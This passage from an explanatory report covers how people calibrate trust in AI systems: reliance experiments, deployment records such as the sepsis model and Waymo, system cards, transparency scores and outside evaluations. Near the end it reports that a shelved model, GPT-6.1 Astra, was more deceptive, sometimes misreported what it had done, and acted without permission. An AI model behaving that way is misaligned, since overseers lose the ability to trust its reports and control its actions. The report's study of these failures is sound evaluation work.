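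| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights reduced under-reliance, since people accepted more of the corrections they needed. The fall in relative self-reliance was not statistically significant, so Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not simply accepting more advice of every kind. That conclusion is a little too confident, because the uncertainty is large enough that the highlights could have lowered relative self-reliance by as much as ten points, which would have cancelled out the benefit. Accuracy was also close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the task may have been too hard for people to judge the explanations.

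Other explanations involve a tradeoff. Examples seem to persuade people whether or not the model's advice is right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed out important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation did. The size of both effects is very uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent.

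A preregistered experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasion can be mistaken for better judgment. In the experiment, 240 people assessed the prices of used cars with advice from a model that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the model's separate outputs for the photographs and the specifications. In each group, some participants also received explanations in words.

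The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right. But participants who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change what participants did, although the researchers had expected it to help participants catch errors.

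Explanations in words raised appropriate reliance by making people follow more of the advice, whether or not it was right. This can improve a combined score because most of the advice was right. If 75 percent of the advice is right, someone who accepts 80 percent of it at random makes the right choice 65 percent of the time (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20). Accepting 90 percent at random raises this to 70 percent, though the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. Researchers should therefore report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately.

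Agreement between two sources is often a good sign outside the laboratory, and the participants had no way to know that it meant nothing in this experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the model's reliability.

*AI, Take the Wheel* also found that teams relied more on two AI systems when the systems agreed. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent when the systems disagreed and only one was right. When both gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose to more than 10 percent, from 1.7 percent overall.

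A second opinion that disagrees with an AI can also mislead people. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier work in which such opinions reduced reliance on the AI whether or not it was right, but Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the helpful interventions. Both may be correct, because a second opinion that makes people doubt all of the AI's advice does reduce over-reliance.

Overall, explanations have helped less than their proponents hoped. *Does More Advice Help?* cites a meta-analysis that found that adding explanations to AI advice made no significant difference to people's performance. Mishra and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

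### Warnings and prompts to think first

A general warning that a model makes mistakes has the same weakness as a random hedge. Suppose such a warning makes the driver with the blurry photographs accept a fifth less advice, both correct and incorrect. Her relative AI reliance falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and her relative self-reliance rises from 0.40 to 0.52. She over-relies in about 10 cases instead of 12 but refuses 16 corrections instead of 10, so her final accuracy drops from 68 to about 64 percent.

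A more specific warning should work better. Kim and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which feedback about a system's limits and typical errors helped people avoid both over-reliance and disuse. For example, if a camera warned drivers only about sleet, they would have a reason to check it in sleet but not to ignore it in sunshine. However, Raees and Papangelis list a poor impression of the AI among the influences that make reliance less appropriate. They cite a study that tried to improve reliance by having people debug a model.

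People may accept wrong advice even after they become suspicious. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use the chatbot to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. They then checked how much of the false information reached people's final answers. Some of the heavily reliant users hesitated over an answer and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the false information. A warning may therefore not protect users if it only prompts them to ask the same chatbot again.

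Kim and colleagues studied an AI assistant that flags a human adviser's errors. In an online simulation, 157 people received a course schedule from an academic adviser, who in some versions overlooked an invalid choice of course. In some versions, the AI visibly caught the mistake. All the final schedules were correct. The adviser's errors lowered people's trust in the adviser, but people did not trust the AI more when it caught them. Participants never had to decide whether to follow the AI's warnings, so the experiment does not show whether they would have. It does suggest that a developer can't count on a record of correct warnings to make people trust the next one.

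Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see any advice, for instance by requiring them to answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it as helpful, and Mishra and colleagues say it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Liu and colleagues warn that it can also cause under-reliance. For example, a driver who has just answered "50" may be reluctant to admit that the camera's "60" is right.

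The standard experiment prompts participants to think for themselves by asking for an answer before showing them the model's advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a procedure of this kind. In a real car, the display shows the speed limit whether or not the driver has looked at the sign, so she may over-rely on it more than participants in these studies do. Researchers can't calculate relative self-reliance without a first answer, but they could show the advice immediately to a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare the two groups' final errors on the problems where the model is wrong.

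The users who relied least on Liu and colleagues' chatbot started by reading the task carefully and edited the text they pasted. The most reliant users often skipped the initial reading and copied whole sections. These are correlations, and careful people may both read tasks closely and catch errors. A 30-second wait would not necessarily make a careless user read the task.

### When trust and reliance move apart

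In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighted words raised relative AI reliance by more than nine percentage points, while the average trust rating stayed almost the same. A developer who had tested the highlights only with a questionnaire would have concluded that they had no effect. A survey would also have made the graduate students who distrusted AI systems but used them at two in the morning look like unlikely users.

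Trust and reliance are still related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI system and intended to rely on it followed its advice more often (correlation 0.425), but their statements explained only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more.

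If a user's current trust affects her next decision, developers could use it to decide when to show explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment on this idea. Its hypotheses are that explanations shown only when a user's trust is low will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance, and will work better than explaining everything to everyone. To do this in a real product, developers would need to ask users about their trust repeatedly or find a way to infer it from their behavior.

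### Trust displays designed with educators

Researchers designed most of these displays themselves and then tested them on strangers. In *Calibrating Trustworthiness*, Coscia, Duwal and colleagues (2026) instead spent a year designing displays with learning engineers (data scientists who build educational software). The engineers were developing a digital textbook that uses a language model, and they needed to spot any of the model's replies that might mislead or discourage students.

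The group first chose five metrics of trustworthiness, made up of 20 measures, then designed displays that mark where a reply violates a measure and let users compare replies. Finally, the learning engineers looked at pairs of replies that the model produced under different instructions and chose the better reply in each pair. With the displays, the engineers agreed with one another more often and noticed risks to teaching that they had overlooked. They still had to use their own judgment when the metrics conflicted, and Coscia and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness can't be reduced to a fully automated score.

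More agreement helps a team make a decision, but it does not show that the decisions improved. If two people each choose the better reply 70 percent of the time, independently, they agree on 58 percent of the pairs. If both follow a display that is right 70 percent of the time, they agree on every pair but are still right only 70 percent of the time. The engineers had also helped to choose the metrics, so they may have found the displays more convincing than classroom teachers would. A useful next step would be to have teachers use the displays on replies with known errors, including some that the displays miss.

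### Experts, stakes, time and attackers

The shortage of experts in these experiments matters because experts, such as radiologists, are more often right where the model is wrong, so their results depend more on relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance has a large effect on novices' results, since they are often wrong where the model is right. Pal and colleagues cite research in which people with little knowledge of a field tended to rely on AI regardless of its accuracy. Experts rejected some bad advice but also dismissed valid suggestions, partly to protect their professional identity. A display that reduces over-reliance among novices could therefore worsen under-reliance among experts.

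Laboratory experiments usually have low stakes. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants a fixed €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer, so someone who improved from the average of 56 percent to a perfect score would have earned less than one extra euro. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer matters much more to them, such as when they are writing to their boss. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate over-reliance in serious work. Liu and colleagues' experiment probably encouraged over-reliance further, because participants had to use the chatbot, might lose pay if they did not, and had too little time to finish without it.

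People may check a model less after using it for a long time. Most studies measure reliance in one-off sessions, and researchers often include many wrong answers to save time. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, half the advice was wrong, which gave people good reason to stay alert. A driver whose camera reads 97 percent of signs correctly sees an average of about 32 correct readings for every wrong one, and may stop looking at the signs. To observe her response to 20 wrong readings, researchers would have to follow her past about 670 signs. They would need to do this for many drivers and keep a separate record of what each sign said.

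Almost none of these experiments include an attacker. Liu and colleagues partly meant the false information in their study to imitate prompt injection, but they fixed it in advance and did not adapt it to the users. A real attacker would choose the errors that people are most likely to accept. In the setting of the used-car experiment, for example, a dishonest seller could alter both the photographs and the specifications in an advertisement so that the model's two assessments agree on a price that is too high.

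Researchers could test for this by combining the two-answer design with the attack experiments described earlier. One group of participants would attack the model under a stated threat model and earn a reward for every wrong answer that a user accepts. The researchers would then compare users' relative self-reliance on these errors and on the model's ordinary mistakes. If it were 70 percent on ordinary mistakes but 20 percent on attacks, a buyer would know not to count on human oversight to stop an attack, even if her staff catch most accidental errors.

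## Records of models in use

Once a hospital has installed a model, or a taxi company has put one on the road, there is a record of what happened to real patients and passengers, as well as results from experiments in situations that researchers designed. The record comes from the conditions in which the model was actually used, so nobody has to guess what those conditions will be. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure and how much the model contributed to it.

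### A sepsis model outside its developer's tests

Epic, which makes software for electronic health records, has a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

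Wong and colleagues measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic and a hospital system in Colorado had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64.

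Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalizations. The model gave an alert for 33 percent of these and 17 percent of the others. At these rates, in 1,000 hospitalizations it would catch about 23 of 70 cases of sepsis, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms, or about seven for every correct alert. There was no sepsis in 95 percent of the hospitalizations without an alert, only slightly more than the 93 percent for all hospitalizations.

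Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The two groups also disagreed about when sepsis begins, which matters because even a correct alert is no use if it arrives after a doctor has started treatment. Both figures may be accurate, but the Michigan figure is closer to what a doctor needs to know.

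Records from a hospital where staff act on the alerts are harder to interpret. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record will show a false alarm. A hospital can avoid this by running a new model for a while without showing anyone the alerts. To measure, to within about five percentage points, the share of sepsis cases the model catches, the hospital would need roughly 340 cases, which would take about 4,900 hospitalizations. A hospital system as large as Michigan's would have that many within two months.

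### Miles, injuries and deaths

A driving record has a natural unit of use, the mile, but deaths are so rare that estimating their rate takes a great many miles. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 they had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND, a US research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate. Solving the 3/n bound for n gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, they would need to drive about 435 million miles.

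Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has almost reached RAND's figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. With human drivers, about three people would have died in crashes over that distance at the 2013 US rate. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, so it reports more common outcomes. The counts in the table are calculated from its published rates and reductions. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but no uncertainty in the human figure.

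| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It takes these drivers' crashes from police reports, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

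The percentage reductions in injury crashes depend on the human crash rate as much as on Waymo's. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, a modest difference. But its rate was 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco and only 65 percent below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. A city official who read only the percentages might think Waymo drove much worse in Los Angeles.

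Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the data, and other researchers have made similar comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Jang also notes that about half of the driverless cars that crash have no passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. Among crashes of comparable severity, 28 percent of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those with human drivers. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44 percent, so empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash causes injury. They can't explain most of Waymo's result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

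This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate, but it provides little evidence about other roads. As Quartz (2026) reports, analysts have noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The haulage company with a mountain route in January could not use Waymo's record to judge how safe its own trucks would be, even if it bought the same software.

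### Reports without a denominator

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a face recognition system leads to a wrongful arrest, someone may report it to an incident database, but usually nobody records how often people used the system without trouble. Suppose one chatbot has 50 reports from a million uses and another has 20 reports from 100,000 uses. The second has 200 reports per million uses and the first has only 50, so someone who compared only the number of reports would choose the worse chatbot.

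Incident reports also depend on who notices the incidents. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite research that found that each incident database uses its own criteria. One participant in their workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage." A rise in reports can therefore mean that a model has become worse, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

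*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tried to adjust the number of self-driving car incidents for how far the cars had driven. It divided the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, by the autonomous miles that companies had driven in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time and the number per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, which is not a sound estimate of the risk because the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California.

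The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a more complete database. Operators of self-driving cars must report their crashes to it, including many too minor for the police. Jang started with 3,773 reports, removed repeated and superseded ones, crashes in parking lots and cases where the car was not driving itself, and was left with 2,450 incidents, 828 of them from 2021 to 2024. The rate from the AI Incident Database implies only about 39 over nearly the same four years. The databases define an incident differently, but the gap suggests how much a database can miss when companies don't have to report.

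Few operators publish their mileage, so Jang compared the types of crash instead of the rates. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that one hit them, while for human drivers the two are equally common. This is encouraging, but a car that brakes too abruptly would also get hit from behind more often, which would make the ratio look better. The mix of crash types would also stay the same if a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type, so it doesn't measure how often they crash.

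Even mandatory crash reports need careful handling. To show that a car had no driver, Waymo enters "None" for the type of operator, while its former competitor Cruise entered "Remote". A researcher who searched only for "None" would find 456 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, all but one of them Waymo's, and miss 120 others. A tow is a poor sign of serious damage, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if it has only a scratch. The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and for at least 237 of the 512 crashes where the form lists a police agency, the description doesn't mention the police.

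### One strike and many causes

An investigation can examine a single failure in much more detail than a database entry but may still not show how much the model contributed. On February 28, 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes what went wrong, based mainly on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

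The site had once been part of a military compound, and the military's main intelligence database still listed it as one. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Before the attack, staff worked on target lists using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which cut the work from hours to minutes. The military had cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

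The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon had not released its own findings when O'Connor (2026) published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on November 26.

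The officials and Palantir could both be right. Software can work as its makers intended and still contribute to a disaster if people depend on it for a check it does not perform. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. This suggests that such a check was feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was faulty.

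It may be impossible to say what share of the blame belongs to the model. If correcting the database, connecting the analyst's notes and reviewing the site would each have prevented the strike, each failure was decisive, and the shares would add up to far more than 100 percent. Investigators could instead ask what would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have started from the same wrong entry but had longer to look at each target.

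To answer that question, investigators would have to compare lists that staff made with and without the software, from similar data and under similar deadlines. Even if the error rates were equal, the software could lead the military to hit more wrong targets. Suppose 2 targets in 1,000 are wrong with either method, but the software lets staff prepare 1,000 targets in the time that 100 used to take. The military would then hit ten times as many wrong targets in the same period. O'Connor cites former officials who say that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

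### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Organizations can also monitor their models continuously. Rao and colleagues studied this monitoring by holding three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and by reviewing 87 papers. They distinguish six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether it stays available, how people interact with it, how secure it is, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society more widely. Human interaction came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it.

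The publication mostly documents problems. Participants said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure or what to do when they found something unusual. One said that in practice people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Methods that suit one use, such as in a bank, may not suit another, such as in a hospital.

Information about how a model is used and how it works is also scattered. When a bank uses another company's chatbot, the bank sees its customers' conversations but not the model's internals, and the developer, who knows how the model works, may not know what the bank uses it for. Sharing the conversations could reveal personal data, and contracts may forbid it. If an update makes the chatbot worse at explaining overdraft fees, the developer may not notice, and the bank may see complaints without knowing that the model has changed.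 Some employees also use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

Participants also struggled to keep up with rapid releases. Records of use are the most realistic evidence about a model, but they take time to collect, and by then the model may have changed. The Michigan study covered patients up to October 2019 and appeared in June 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model. Waymo was much faster and on September 24 announced its results up to June 2026.

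Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. Waymo defends this as common practice in road safety research, since dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each. But suppose a new version drove 10 million of the 271.3 million miles and caused serious injuries as often as human drivers do. It would have about two such crashes, raising the total from three to five if the other versions' record stayed the same. The overall reduction would still be 91 percent, so hardly anyone would notice that the new version was no better than a human driver.

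Waymo therefore tests each new version before release and uses the driving record to check whether those tests work. The record can reveal some problems fairly quickly. Waymo's cars now drive roughly 4 million miles a week. If they all switched to a new version, about four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that it causes serious injuries no more often than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths, using the national rate, would take about 16 months without a fatal crash, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

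## Disclosure documents and outside evaluations

Buyers who can't wait for a long record of use have to rely on what a developer publishes when it releases a model and what outsiders have had time to check.

### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each model. The card would include the model's purpose, a description of the test data, and separate results for different conditions and groups of people. The haulage company would learn from a good card for the sign classifier that accuracy was 97 percent in clear weather and 60 percent in sleet, and that nobody had tested the classifier against stickers.

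Developers of large language models now publish much longer reports, called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages. It covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, false statements and deception, and includes results from outside groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). About one page is about the model's data and training, and nearly 30 are about how well people and programs can monitor the model for misbehavior.

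Readers with access to the released model can repeat tests that use public questions, but not those that use private prompts or unreleased versions of the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that system cards often give few details about how developers reached their results. Readers also can't see which tests a developer left out. A developer that ran 40 tests and published the best 30 could produce the same card as one that ran only those 30.

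### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power (34 indicators); the model itself (30); and its distribution and use (36). Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, using AI agents to help find information and checking the agents' findings by hand.

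| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, they disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with test questions, so readers can't tell how far memorized answers raised the models' test scores.

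The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but in 2025 they also changed many of the indicators and added companies, so some of the fall may come from harder indicators and a different mix of companies. Companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score is much higher than in 2023.

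A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is trustworthy. Only ten of the 100 indicators concern the model's risks and the measures against them, so a company could disclose nothing about either and still score 90. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into reporting.

### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

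Disclosures would be more useful to buyers if they showed how much evidence exists for a particular use. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes showing this by grading a system on five dimensions for one stated task. Level 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension, level 2 that someone has taken basic steps, level 3 that the work is systematic, and level 4 that it is comprehensive. For each dimension, an expert who knows the system assigns the highest level whose requirements the system fully meets.

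The table shows the grades from their two trial cases, with a shortened version of what level 3 requires.

| Dimension | Main requirements for level 3 | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterization | systematic tests on the task, with an estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | systematic measurement of several kinds, with limits explained to users | 2 | 1 |
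| Transparency | users understand roughly how the system works | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | protection against misuse, tested by red teaming; known training data | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | established usability tests and thorough documentation | 3 | 1 |

In the first case, an analyst uses ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to answer questions about nuclear science while checking reports for compliance with nonproliferation agreements. ChatGPT had results on general science questions but none on nuclear science, so it got level 2 for performance. The researchers knew of only one public set of nuclear science questions, which contained 100. If ChatGPT had answered 80 correctly, its accuracy on similar questions would still be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

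ChatGPT got level 1 for transparency because users can't inspect its parameters, although its ability to explain its answers would help it toward level 2. It got level 2 for safety and security. Its guardrails met some of the requirements for level 3, but users could not verify its security measures and had to send their questions to OpenAI.

PhaseNet finds the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings from ground sensors, which is the first step in identifying a seismic event. Steinmetz and colleagues graded a group of PhaseNet models trained on Italian data. The models find about 80 percent of arrivals, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points. They got level 3 for performance because researchers had measured both figures on the right task. Researchers had also measured some bias in the data, but nobody had estimated robustness, so that dimension stayed at level 1. Safety and usability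 were also at level 1, because PhaseNet has no guardrails and requires programming skills.

The performance grade describes how well people know a system's performance. A model that gets 55 percent of answers right in thorough tests could get level 4, while one that would get 95 percent right could get level 1 if nobody had tested it. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore want developers to present the grades alongside performance figures. But a hurried buyer could easily mistake a "3" for a quality score of three out of four.

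The paper acknowledges that some of the criteria are subjective, and it doesn't report whether two experts would give the same system the same grades. It also reports no test of whether the grades change users' trust, only that its authors have found the model very useful in discussions. Researchers could run such a test by giving the grades to half of a group of analysts and comparing how often each half accepts right and wrong answers.

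### Labels for people who won't read a report

A driver choosing a car is unlikely to study five grades, so a trust label reduces the evidence to a mark showing that the system has passed an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people about such labels and surveyed 302. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about a model's performance.

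This is evidence that labels persuade people, but not that buyers understand what a label covers or that the label leads them to trust a good model more than a bad one. A better test would be to show drivers a labeled camera and ask whether the auditor had checked it in sleet or against stickers. If most drivers wrongly answered yes, the label would be raising their trust beyond what the evidence supports.

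### How long outsiders get

Outside evaluators can check some things that readers can't. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, accepts that, where outside assessment is appropriate, evaluators can help confirm developers' safety claims and add independence and expertise. Several evaluation organizations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators who follow it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest so that readers can judge how independent the work was.

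One of these disclosures concerns SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with an Astra model before its release. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

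If a team has a 10 percent chance of finding a certain flaw on each day it works, it has a 34 percent chance of finding it within four days and an 88 percent chance within 20. A report that the team found no such flaw is therefore much weaker evidence after four days than after 20, and a reader who doesn't know how long the team had can't tell how strong the evidence is.

Evaluators may also test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. For the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26, got the updated release candidates from OpenAI only on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13. The early access was still useful, because SecureBio found a weakness in one version's refusals and OpenAI corrected it before the release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a less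 satisfactory case, in which AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked generally against GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power." A company may give no time at all to an evaluator who insists on 20 days.

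### How independent the evaluators are

In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. That access should reveal much more than a few days with a finished model would. But NPR notes that Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and that neither firm addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture would probably not meet.

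Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to AI companies. METR, a prominent one, disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research center with some of their staff, and some people who worked directly on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR says it takes no other payment from the companies and controls its own methods.

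AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose some ties of this kind, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it misses important ones. The form's employment question is whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, and the answer on the form was "No". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

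Strict rules against ties to AI companies would leave few people to evaluate the models. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. That is a reason to allow ties, but it does not justify leaving them undisclosed. Bak-Coleman points to a compromise from two American heart associations. Their experts may discuss a product if they have a tie to a competitor, but they may not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. Similarly, evaluators with recent ties could help run the tests but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

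Better disclosure would not change who chooses the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies they assess. But independent evaluators could still use unsound methods. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) notes that few existing resources for evaluating AI systems come with evidence that the resources themselves work in practice.

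### A model that failed its developer's tests

A developer's own tests can still lead it to withhold a model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 28, 2026) describes OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

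Giving up a planned product is expensive, so OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it takes at least some of its tests seriously. But the company had to judge how to weigh different faults. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that a model must stay within its task without becoming lazy whenever it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but it fell short of the company's standard for safety and alignment.

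Outsiders have no common scale for judging that decision. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* points out that the original report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Suppose the model misreported its actions in 3 percent of OpenAI's test tasks and its predecessor did so in 1 percent. If another company reported a rate of 2 percent for its model on its own tasks, nobody could tell whether that model was better than the one OpenAI shelved. A shared set of tasks would make the rates comparable, though people would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

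### Why developers withhold details

Publishing some details of an evaluation could help people do harm. UK AISI summarizes an article in which Canada's AI safety institute argues for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as test data on biological weapons and details of jailbreaks. Publishing test questions can also make them unreliable for testing later models.

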